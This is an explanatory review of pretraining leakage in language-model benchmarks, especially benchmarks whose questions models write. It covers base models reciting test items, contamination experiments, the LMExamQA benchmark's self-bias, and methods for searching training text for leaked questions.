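# Pretraining leakage in benchmarks built from model-generated questions, and generation from source snippets as a remedy

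## What pretraining leakage is, and how it reaches questions written by a model

Pretraining leakage occurs when a large language model can answer a test question by recalling its training text, although the test is meant to measure something else, such as reading or reasoning. The score then overstates the ability being tested. Researchers have studied the problem since at least 2020, but it has taken a new form now that language models write many of the tests. The model that writes the questions was trained on much the same web text as the models that will answer them, and sometimes one model does both. One common remedy is to give the writing model a short passage from a document and instruct it to ask only about that passage.

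### Training text, tests and recall

A language model predicts words from the words around them. Developers first train it on an enormous general collection of text, much of it copied from the web, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. This stage is called pretraining. In the shorter stages that follow, together called post-training, developers train the model on particular tasks such as answering questions.

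The finished model's weights retain much of the content of the training text, though not an archive of it. Stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, is what a model can state from its weights alone. It extends only to the training cutoff, the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. Some of it is stored word for word. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If a model receives only "Jerica is" and continues with "twice Louis' age", the exact wording of one of the problems, it has very probably memorised that problem.

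A benchmark is a set of inputs with the desired outputs and a method of scoring. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. The questions are a sample, and the score is evidence about how the model will do on questions that its developers never trained it on. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one with prior access to the answer key. An evaluator usually cannot check whether a language model had similar access, because developers seldom publish their training text, and the collections are so large that even the developers may not know everything in them.

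*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) uses "leakage" for any flaw in test data that gives a model information it should not have. Test-set contamination is a narrower case, in which the training text contains the benchmark's own questions or answers. Pretraining leakage includes contamination, but also cases where the training text supplies an answer without containing the question.

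### An invented snippet

A few more terms describe how a model writes a benchmark. The generator is the model that writes the questions, and the tested model is the one whose ability the benchmark should measure. They may be the same model. Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a benchmark that it wrote, labelled or graded itself. A source snippet is the short passage that the generator receives as material. Here is an invented one:

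> Carrow Point lighthouse first shone in 1874. A Paris workshop supplied its Fresnel lens. In 1931 the keeper, Ada Renwick, moved the light to a lower gallery because low cloud hid it on winter nights.

A grounded question has an answer that the snippet states or implies. For example, "In which year did the keeper of Carrow Point move the light?" is grounded, and its answer is 1931. No training text before this one can contain that answer, because the lighthouse does not exist. The same fact could also be tested with a cloze question, a fill-in-the-blank question made by deleting words from an existing text: "In ____ the keeper, Ada Renwick, moved the light to a lower gallery."

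A generator could also ask which city the lens came from. That question is grounded too, but a model that knows something about lighthouses might well guess Paris, where workshops made many such lenses. Or it could ask who invented the Fresnel lens. The snippet does not give the answer (Augustin-Jean Fresnel), so the question is not grounded, and nearly any large model can answer it. A closed-book check, in which a model is given each question without its source, would show whether stored knowledge is enough to answer it. The model would probably miss the year, name the inventor correctly, and might or might not get the city.

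### Four routes into the benchmark

In the simplest case, a model asked for a question about lighthouses may reproduce an old quiz question and its answer from its training text. The question looks new to whoever requested it. This is a realistic worry because *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have had only pretraining, write out complete test questions that were nowhere in their input. If the tested model learned from the same web pages, the new benchmark contains contaminated questions from the start, and keeping it private does not help.

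A generator can word a question in a new way and still ask about a fact that both it and the tested model have memorised, as with the question about Fresnel. A search for copied text would not flag such a question. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They instructed a model to write new questions with supporting passages, using entirely different entities and facts from those in an example and making each passage necessary for the answer. They then gave the questions without the passages to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still answered between 18% and 53% correctly, depending on the model and the type of question. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses or inferences from the wording, but Liu and colleagues also observe that such questions often reuse well-known entities,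 as one would expect if the generator draws on its stored knowledge.

Writing questions from a snippet does not by itself prevent leakage, because the snippet may have been in the training text. If Carrow Point were real and the three sentences came from a local history website, a model could have learned the year 1931 from that site. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported an early case of this. An automatic search for overlaps flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading tests, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP. Inspection showed that the source passages were in GPT-3's training text but the questions and answers were not. The paper concluded that the model had gained only background information and could not have memorised the answer to a specific question.

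That conclusion holds for the question's wording but is less reassuring about the answer, which in a reading test is usually in the passage. Angulo and colleagues classify this situation as a separate type of contamination, which they call derivative. Their example is a private clinical genomics benchmark that specialists build from published case reports. Nobody has leaked the questions, but the reports are in ordinary web collections, so a model can retrieve the documented association instead of working it out. They argue that the problem is endemic in fields such as law and medicine, where an answer must be publicly documented as true before anyone can use it in a test.

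In the remaining route, the benchmark's makers publish it and later models train on it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly new benchmarks spread into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also names blog posts, teaching materials, written-up solutions, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a better score. Withholding the file is only a partial defence, because running the test on a commercial model sends the questions to the company that operates it, and the company may later train on a sample of its traffic. Sculley and colleagues therefore recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network.

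Questions can also return through synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) documents this in programming benchmarks and distinguishes three sources of leakage: test data directly in the training text, test data that arrives through synthetic data, and overfitting when developers select a model.

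To check for direct leakage, they searched GitHub for the problems in HumanEval, then the standard programming benchmark. Every problem appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99. They also gave a commercial model fragments of HumanEval problems that were too vague to specify what the program should do, and it returned the benchmark's solution exactly.

Matton and colleagues tested the effect of synthetic data by adding evol-instruct, a popular model-written training set, when fine-tuning a model from Cohere. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9%, but its score on LBPP, a set of 161 new, harder problems that people wrote for the study, did not change. Many items in evol-instruct closely resemble HumanEval problems, but the researchers could not establish why. The benchmark may have leaked into the synthetic set, or the set may be large enough to cover most short programming exercises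 anyone would think of.

Overfitting in model selection happens when a developer compares several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best HumanEval score. This also inflates the score, but it is not pretraining leakage because no test question enters the training text.

Synthetic copies don't have to share any wording with the original. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned models on items that matched test questions in content but not in wording. At realistic rates of contamination, this raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark about as much as training on exact copies did, or more. A filter that looks for matching strings would miss such items.

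### What the test is for

Whether a known fact counts as leakage depends on what the test is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues state as a principle that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets the system reach its score through something other than the claimed ability.

The question about the Paris lens is fair in a quiz on the history of lighthouses, and a model that learned the answer in pretraining deserves the mark. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects the recall of facts, uses two sets of questions like this, SimpleQA and EntityQuestions. Its models answer without documents, because the study is about recall. Such a test works only if the fact is in the training text, but it is worse if the question is there too, because a model that has memorised one question and its answer may fail when asked for the same fact in other words.

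The same lens question is a bad one for a test of reading, because when the tested model receives the snippet and answers "Paris", nobody can tell whether it used the snippet. Established tests have this problem too. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that five models answered mostly between 25% and 32% of the questions in SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia paragraphs, without the paragraphs. The problem is worse in tests of retrieval, in which a system must first find the right document and then answer from it. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered between 50% and 75% of the questions in three such benchmarks with no document, so it would have scored respectably on any of them even with a poor search tool.

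| What the test should measure | If the training text contains the fact that answers the question | If it contains the question with its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | The test needs this | Spoils the question |
| Reading a supplied passage | Spoils the question | Spoils the question |
| Retrieving the right document | Spoils the question | Spoils the question |
| Predicting an outcome from earlier evidence | Spoils the question | Spoils the question |

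Definitions of contamination that ignore a test's purpose can miss this kind of leakage. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) define contamination as training data derived from the test set, whether as a copy, a paraphrase or an extract. Their definition excludes a web page that independently states the fact being tested. That is right for a test of factual knowledge, which, as they point out, depends on what a model learned in training. But the same page undermines a reading test, because a model can answer from memory instead of from the passage, and removing every trace of the test set from the training text would not fix this.

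### How much leakage adds to a score

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let λ be the share of a benchmark's questions that have leaked to a given model, a the model's accuracy on the clean questions, and m its accuracy on the leaked ones. Then:

observed accuracy = (1 − λ)a + λm

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of clean questions (a = 0.60) and 95% of leaked ones (m = 0.95), and a fifth of the benchmark has leaked (λ = 0.20). The observed accuracy is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.67, which is 7 points too high. Rearranging the formula gives the inflation as λ(m − a), here 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07. The same amount of leakage therefore helps a weak model more than a strong one, because the weak model has more to gain on each leaked question.

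The formula assumes that leaked and clean questions are equally difficult, which is hard to verify. The GPT-3 paper compared scores on whole benchmarks with scores on the subsets that its search had not flagged. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean subset. Leakage could explain the drop, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar one, so the flagged questions may just have been easier. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring inflation against a clean model, one trained on data not contaminated by the test. Such a model is rarely available outside a laboratory.

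The value of m is also not always close to 1. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme experiment in which small models were trained on test sets, together with the related training sets and prompts. LLaMA-2 7B went from 43% to 96% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found far smaller effects. Singh built 2,048 programming tasks, each with four candidate answers and no way to deduce the right one, and fine-tuned pairs of models so that each model in a pair trained on the answers to a different half of the tasks. On the tasks whose answers it had seen, a model scored only 3.2 to 10.7 points higher than its partner, which scored about 25% by chance. These figures do not carry over to pretraining, because the models saw the answers during fine-tuning, but they are a reason not to assume that a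 model will correctly answer every question whose answer was in its training text.

If every model gains equally from leakage, all the scores rise and the order stays the same. The order can change when λ differs between models. For example, a second model might have a higher true accuracy than the one above, 0.64, but have seen only 5% of the questions. Its observed accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.64 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.656, so it would rank below the weaker model, which scores 0.67. If 20% of the questions had leaked to both models, the better model would have stayed ahead with 0.702, but its lead would have shrunk from 4 points to 3.2.

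Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Matton and colleagues found that models ranked differently on HumanEval and on their new problems. Mistral Large, for instance, dropped from first to fifth of 28, but the new problems were also harder, which can change rankings even without leakage. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the rankings of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Their method could detect larger changes, since a model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places. However, the 47 models come from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which are now several generations old. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes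 a newer model that falls from first to last of four when leaked questions earn no credit.

Neither comparison used a benchmark written by one of the ranked models. There is more reason to expect unequal leakage in such a benchmark, because the choice of questions depends on the generator's stored knowledge, and closely related models probably share more of that knowledge than its competitors do.

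## Base models that write out test questions they were not shown

The four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* differ widely in how many test questions they write out from memory. One reproduced almost all of HumanEval.

### Letting a model run on past its answer

Evaluators usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples and then a new question. A base model only continues text, so after its answer it tends to carry on in the same format with another question and answer. The software normally cuts this off. The study removed the cut-off, let four public models write until they reached a length limit, and compared the extra text with the benchmark's test set. The comparison excluded the question and solved examples in the prompt, which a model could have copied.

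A test item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. The reproduction could differ in capitalization, spacing or the order of the options, but paraphrases and equivalent answers did not count. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just write another program that worked.

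This is stronger evidence than an older test, in which researchers give a model the first half of a question and check whether it produces the second. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that a model can complete a test prompt without having trained on it. The continuation test does not give the model a half-question to complete.

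The table gives the share of each test set that the models wrote out in full. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, GPQA-Main contains graduate-level ones, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell whom a sentence refers to.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
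| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

On several of the study's 20 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA and MATH-500, no model produced a complete match. When ERNIE recited test questions, it often followed the order of the test set. After answering one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four with their solutions and kept the misspelling "examble" from the original. In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote were complete matches. The order suggests that ERNIE's training text contained the test file or a copy of it, since a model would be unlikely to reproduce questions in sequence if they were scattered over many web pages.

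### False matches and missed ones

WinoGrande's match rates probably don't reflect leakage. Its sentences were written in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one sentence, Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so somebody "always got the easier cases" (Maria). The other sentence changes "easier" to "harder" (Sarah). A model with one sentence of a pair in its prompt can write the other without having seen it before. All four models match at nearly the same rate, including the two that reproduce little from other benchmarks, as one would expect if the pairs explain the matches.

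DROP may have the same weakness, although the paper does not discuss it. Several DROP questions share one passage, often an account of an American football game. A model could copy the passage from its prompt and then write a question about who scored first, which the benchmark's writers may also have asked. The four models' rates on DROP are again close together, between 1.9% and 3.3%.

The strict rule also misses a lot of leakage. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 questions as HumanEval with more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ from the originals. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with that benchmark's own solution. By the strict figure, HumanEval+ appears almost free of leakage, even though the model has evidently memorized the questions.

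A model may also have learned a paraphrase of an item, or know the item well enough to answer it without reciting it, so the paper warns that a figure of zero means only that its test found nothing.

### What the Anti-Hack score measures

The study calculates an Anti-Hack score to show how much of a model's score depends on recited items. This is the number of correct answers in a normal test run, with every leaked question marked wrong, divided by the original number of questions. The averages over the 20 benchmarks change as follows.

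| Model | Ordinary average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first to last. The order in the right-hand column is the same if a match requires only the question and not the answer. The small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3 are, if anything, too large, because more than a third of each comes from the doubtful WinoGrande matches.

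ERNIE's low Anti-Hack score does not show that it is the weakest of the four models. The score sets m, the accuracy on leaked questions, to zero in the inflation formula given earlier, which leaves (1 − λ)a, the contribution of the clean questions. ERNIE recited 80.1% of the GSM8K questions, so a model with the same leaked questions could score no more than 19.9%, even if it answered every question correctly. ERNIE scored 17.21%, so it correctly answered about 86% of the questions it had not recited, while the best of the other three models scored 85% on the whole test.

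On GPQA-Main, by contrast, leakage could account for ERNIE's entire lead over the other three models. ERNIE's ordinary score was 59%, but the published figures imply that it answered 76% of the recited questions correctly and only 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test.

One could also remove the leaked questions from the test instead of marking them wrong. The paper does not do this, but calculating it from the paper's tables gives ERNIE an average of roughly 84, still about four points ahead of the next model. That average is probably too high, because ERNIE may have memorised many questions it did not recite, and its HumanEval score would depend on six remaining problems, all of which it solved. The Anti-Hack score is conservative because it also removes credit for questions the model could have answered without having memorised them. Neither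 figure estimates true ability, because that would require new questions.

### Copies of a test set in pretraining

Nobody outside the four companies knows how often the test questions appeared in the training text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled that number in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights, and each was trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. The copies replaced web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

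With up to 10 copies, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated models, which could solve almost none of the problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached their ceiling at the highest copy counts. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. This is heavy contamination, since for the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text and 3,162 copies make up nearly two thirds.

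The models had learned the wording of the problems. When the researchers rephrased the problems or changed the numbers, the largest model never scored above 0.04%, however many copies its training data contained. Models larger than these depend less on exact wording. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on paraphrased MMLU test questions, and its score on the originals rose from 55% to at least 86%.

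A single copy had almost no effect on the score but a clear one on the test loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct solutions, token by token. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss L to the amount of computation C used in training:

L = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

Here C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean training text, the estimated E was 3.594, equivalent to a probability of about 3% for a typical correct token. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test set had a lower loss than this. With 316 copies, E fell to 0.0347, equivalent to a probability of about 97% per token.

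They conclude that one copy can help a model more than unlimited computation on clean text. This conclusion depends on indefinitely extending a curve fitted to five small models, and they acknowledge that it may conflict with earlier work in which a single exposure had little effect. They have firmer evidence for the underlying observation that a model's probabilities can shift towards a test solution well before it can write that solution out.

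It is hard to say how many copies a large commercial model would need. Matton and colleagues found HumanEval problems on GitHub a median of 99 times, close to the point where scores jumped in this experiment, but a modern training collection is vastly larger, which dilutes the copies. Heavily contaminated models lost some of their advantage when Schaeffer and colleagues continued training them on fresh web text. But large commercial models have far more than 344 million weights, and larger models memorised more readily.

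### From continuing a list to writing "new" questions

A model that recites test items when it continues a list of questions could also recite them when someone asks for new ones. The request gives a subject and a format, and often includes a few questions from an existing benchmark as examples. This resembles the prompt in the continuation test, so if the model has memorised the benchmark, the benchmark's items are among the most likely continuations. Asking for new questions helps only if the model can recognise which of the questions it produces already exist.

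This is an inference, because neither study asked a model to write new questions. One reason to expect less recitation in practice is that most generators have been through post-training, which can overwrite memorised text. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their more contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems, the loss on the test set went up.

Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, also matters. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. The continuation test used zero on 18 of its 20 benchmarks and 0.2 on the other two. People who generate questions often choose a higher temperature to get more variety. In the MATH experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, down to the level of uncontaminated models.

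Long passages are the hardest to reproduce exactly, because one wrong token can change everything after it. If a model has an average loss of 0.05 per token on a memorised text, the chance of reproducing T tokens exactly at temperature 1 is e^(−0.05T). That is 37% for a 20-token quiz question but less than 1% for a 100-token worked solution.

Post-training doesn't fully remove the problem, and it can add memorised material. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models can output text identical or very close to their post-training examples. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a post-trained model, on tasks from the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench. The researchers prompted it to list its instructions, and on 34 of 66 tasks an automatic judge found rules in the list that appeared only in the benchmark's hidden tests. For its predecessor,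 Kimi-K3, the figure was 6 of 66.

*From Small to Large* (2026), by contrast, found no sign of verbatim memorisation in a test on medical examination questions. It gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked it to finish them. Of 2,160 attempts, 10 matched the original nearly word for word when the prompt named the dataset, and 4 when it did not. These models may simply have seen less of these benchmarks than ERNIE saw of OpenBookQA.

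The closest thing to a direct test comes from makers of synthetic training data, who have models write enormous numbers of questions and then search the output for benchmark items. In *QVAC Genesis III*, Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) had the model QwQ-32B write multiple-choice questions from web passages, then turned the questions into 159.6 million teaching documents. They confirmed contamination in 17 documents, about one in nine million, where the model had repeated GSM8K and MMLU questions word for word. The same search found 313 cases in Cosmopedia-v2, an older synthetic collection a quarter of the size.

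Two other audits looked for shorter overlaps, and so flagged more text:

- *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) removed 579 model-written textbooks, about 0.07% of its collection by length, because each shared at least one 13-word sequence with a test set.
- *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) had models rewrite web pages and found a shared 10-word sequence in at most 0.057% of the results.

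A shared sequence may be a stock phrase or come from the source page, so these figures probably overstate how often a model recited a test item.

Verbatim copying therefore seems rare when a generator works from a supplied text. None of the three projects generated questions without a source, when a generator relies most on its memory. Their searches also look only for matching text. Yang and colleagues searched by meaning and had GPT-4 judge the closest pairs. They found rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 wrote. Some of those may be coincidence, as with the overlap between HumanEval and evol-instruct.

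*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023) presents an early benchmark whose questions were written by a model without any source text. The paper acknowledges that these questions may replicate what the model saw in pretraining, and it checks them for similarity to existing text.

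## LMExamQA: questions written from the model's own knowledge

*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* introduces LMExamQA, a benchmark of 10,000 questions. Yushi Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions and grade the answers.

The researchers chose this design after testing GPT-4 as a grader on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It misjudged 18 of 100 answers from LLaMA, an early open model. They believed the main cause was GPT-4's limited knowledge of the subjects, so they had the grader write the questions too, with instructions to write only questions it could answer.

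### How GPT-4 wrote and graded the test

1. The researchers picked 1,000 subjects at random from the categories in Google Trends, which include cosmetic surgery and health policy.
2. GPT-4 wrote ten questions on each subject. Three needed answers of up to 20 words, and the other seven needed up to 100. The prompt told GPT-4 to make sure that it could answer its own questions confidently.
3. Eight other models answered the questions with no documents to consult, so the whole test was closed-book.
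4. GPT-4 rated each answer for accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness, then gave it an overall mark from 1 to 5. The grading prompt allowed GPT-4 to treat its own answer as the correct one.
5. GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions for a sample of 1,000 answers that had received full marks. For example, the model Flan-T5 correctly named silicon as the main material in semiconductor devices. GPT-4 then asked about silicon's advantages, and Flan-T5 replied that silicon is a nonrenewable resource, which GPT-4 marked wrong.

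GPT-4 itself classified 22% of the questions as asking for a fact, such as which organisation publishes the World Economic Outlook report. It classified 43% as asking for an explanation and 35% as asking for analysis, for example of the effects of divorce on children.

Bai and colleagues argue that this method deals with leakage because GPT-4 can write new questions periodically. If some questions overlap with training text, a better prompt can produce replacements. Writing new questions helps when later models train on a published test, but not with what the generator has memorised, since every batch comes from the same weights. New batches would also need new subjects or prompts, because the researchers set GPT-4's temperature to zero, where the same prompt produces nearly the same questions each time.

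### The search for copied questions

GPT-4's training text is not public, so the researchers searched Google and the Flan collection for copies of the model's questions instead. They looked up 100 randomly chosen questions on Google and kept the most similar query for each. They compared all 10,000 questions with Flan, a post-training dataset of 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks. For that comparison they used BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

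They then scored each question against its closest match with ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the usual form of the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Scores range from 0 for texts with no word in common to 1 for identical texts. One of the pairs in the paper consists of GPT-4's question "How has the rise of e-commerce impacted the grocery and food retail industry?" and a question returned by Google, "How has e-commerce changed the retail industry?" The questions have 13 and 7 words and share six in order (how, has, e-commerce, the, retail, industry), so they score 2 × 6 / (13 + 7) = 0.60.

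The average was 0.293 for Google and 0.046 for Flan. Bai and colleagues conclude that most of the questions appear in neither source. They add that GPT-4's questions are more specific than the ones they found, so a model could not answer them just by repeating what it had memorised.

The first conclusion is reasonable for the places they searched, but the average could be this low even if a few questions were copied. If five of the 100 questions were exact copies and the rest averaged 0.256, the overall average would still be 0.293. Reporting how many questions had a very high score would have been more informative.

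The Flan average is harder to interpret. Some Flan examples include long passages, and ROUGE-L in its usual form penalises differences in length. A 12-word question copied in full into a 300-word example would score only 24/312, or 0.08. Flan is also post-training material, so its absence from the questions is weak evidence about copying from pretraining text.

The second conclusion does not follow from the search, because the researchers compared questions with other questions and did not look for pages that state the answers. A low ROUGE-L score also does not mean that two questions ask about different facts. "Who invented the Fresnel lens?" and "Which physicist designed the lens used in lighthouses?" have the same answer and score 0.31, close to the Google average. The paper's own results give another reason to distrust ROUGE-L, whose scores for answers had a correlation of only 0.16 with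 human ratings, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4's marks.

### What the scores measure

GPT-4 also wrote a reference answer to each question. Human experts checked 100 of these and judged them all correct. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 has enough knowledge of the subjects to grade other models. The same result would be expected if GPT-4 wrote questions only from its stored knowledge, as it was prompted to do.

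This would not matter much in a test of factual knowledge if the questions were a fair sample of each subject. But they sample only what the generator knows. Let G be the facts that the generator knows and T the facts that the tested model knows. If the generator chooses evenly from G, the expected score is:

expected score = |G ∩ T| / |G|

The test measures the share of the generator's knowledge that the tested model also has. Suppose a subject consists of 100 facts and the generator knows 70 of them. Two other models know 60 facts each, but one shares 55 with the generator and the other only 45. They would score 79% and 64%, even though they know the same number of facts, and the generator would score 100% on its own test. Self-bias can therefore arise before any grading.

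The researchers found some evidence that models differ in the questions they generate. They had four models write questions on the same 20 subjects and mapped the questions by meaning. Within a subject, each model's questions were distributed differently.

The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks from GPT-4. The two LLaMA models had five solved examples in their prompts.

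| Model | Facts | Explanation | Analysis | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 83.9 | 53.2 | 38.1 | 54.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 88.2 | 62.7 | 48.1 | 62.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.9 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.5 |
| ChatGPT | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.3 |

ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B score so close to the maximum that a stronger model could score only slightly higher. Bai and colleagues recommend comparing answers directly instead. When GPT-4 chose the better of two answers, ChatGPT beat Vicuna 68% of the time.

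Vicuna is LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on 70,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT. Fine-tuning raised the model's score by only six points on questions of fact but by 60 on questions of analysis. The researchers infer that it taught the model how to answer and added little knowledge. If they are right, much of the score for "analysis" depends on presenting familiar material in a form that GPT-4 favors. GPT-4 does seem to have such preferences. The researchers had ChatGPT reword Vicuna's answers and human annotators select 100 rewordings that were as good as the originals, and GPT-4 preferred the rewordings.

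The follow-up questions were meant to test deeper understanding, and the paper's appendix concedes that in a single round a model may just recall text it has seen. The follow-ups did separate the weaker models. LLaMA-65B received full marks on only 53% of them, even though each followed a question it had already answered well, compared with 92% for Vicuna and 100% for ChatGPT. But GPT-4 wrote the follow-up questions from memory too, so a high score on them is no better evidence of reasoning than a high score on the first-round questions.

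### Four examiners instead of one

To address the reliance on GPT-4, the researchers used peer examination, in which several models take turns as examiner. Claude, ChatGPT, Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) and Vicuna-13B each wrote 100 questions on 20 subjects and marked the other three models' answers. The researchers combined the results.

As an examiner, Claude gave full marks to 41% or 42% of each model's answers, while the other three examiners gave full marks to between 92% and 100%. The researchers attribute this gap to Claude's strictness, especially about coherence, but each examiner also used its own questions, which could explain part of the difference. The near-perfect scores on LMExamQA may be partly due to lenient grading.

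Claude had the highest average, 98.0%, against 77% to 80% for the others, but it was also the only model that Claude did not mark. To correct for this, the researchers rescaled the marks so that the best model under each examiner received 100. The averages then ranged from 97.8 for Bard to 99.7 for Claude, with Vicuna second. But Vicuna is last in the paper's overall ranking, behind Claude, ChatGPT and Bard, presumably because that ranking is based on direct comparisons of answers. The overall ranking matches a popular leaderboard based on human votes.

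Bai and colleagues designed peer examination to widen the range of questions and balance the graders' biases. It can do both, but it does little about leakage. All four examiner models generated questions from their own knowledge, under the same instruction to ask only what they could confidently answer. Their training text probably overlapped heavily, and a vote among them cannot remove the effect of knowledge they all share.

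### Searching training text for questions and facts

Better searches are now possible for models whose training text is public. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an exact search of internet-scale text collections. The search splits a test item into overlapping 50-character pieces and calculates the proportion that occur in the collection. For reading tests, it looks up the passage instead of the question, so it can also show that a source was in the training text.

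Searching for exact copies can lead to the same mistaken inference as the LMExamQA check. For *QUENCH*, Khan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) collected 400 questions from human quiz competitions and found no exact copies in four open collections. They concluded that a model's performance on the quiz is "unrelated to memorization". But the questions are about real people, places and companies, and every model did worse on those about India. The researchers suspect this is because training text is mostly North American. If so, performance depends heavily on what the models remember.

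Other methods can find reworded questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches for similar wording and can match problems that differ only in their numbers, such as "Alice has 8 pens" and "Alice has 5 pens". *BenchMarker* (2026) uses web search as a substitute for training text, much as Bai and colleagues did. In its tests, web search was more accurate than exact lookup in open collections at identifying multiple-choice questions that were online.

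Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for text similar in meaning to test problems. They converted all of its post-training data and 1% of its pretraining text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A second model then judged whether the closest matches were equivalent to the test problems. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They also tested filters that developers had used on earlier models, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these matches.

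The second step is necessary because a close embedding does not prove leakage. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the texts closest to another benchmark's questions, excluding equivalent ones, the model's score on that benchmark barely changed. Some developers now combine both kinds of search. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that such a filter removed only 0.09% of the models' post-training samples, but these matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

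All of these methods look for versions of the question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that evaluators should instead ask whether a model has seen any related information that is enough to indicate the answer. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, ran this kind of search for Pythia, another open model. They took questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and searched Pythia's pretraining text for documents that contained both the answer and the main names in the question. If none was suitable, they searched by meaning. A language model judged whether each document was enough to answer the question.

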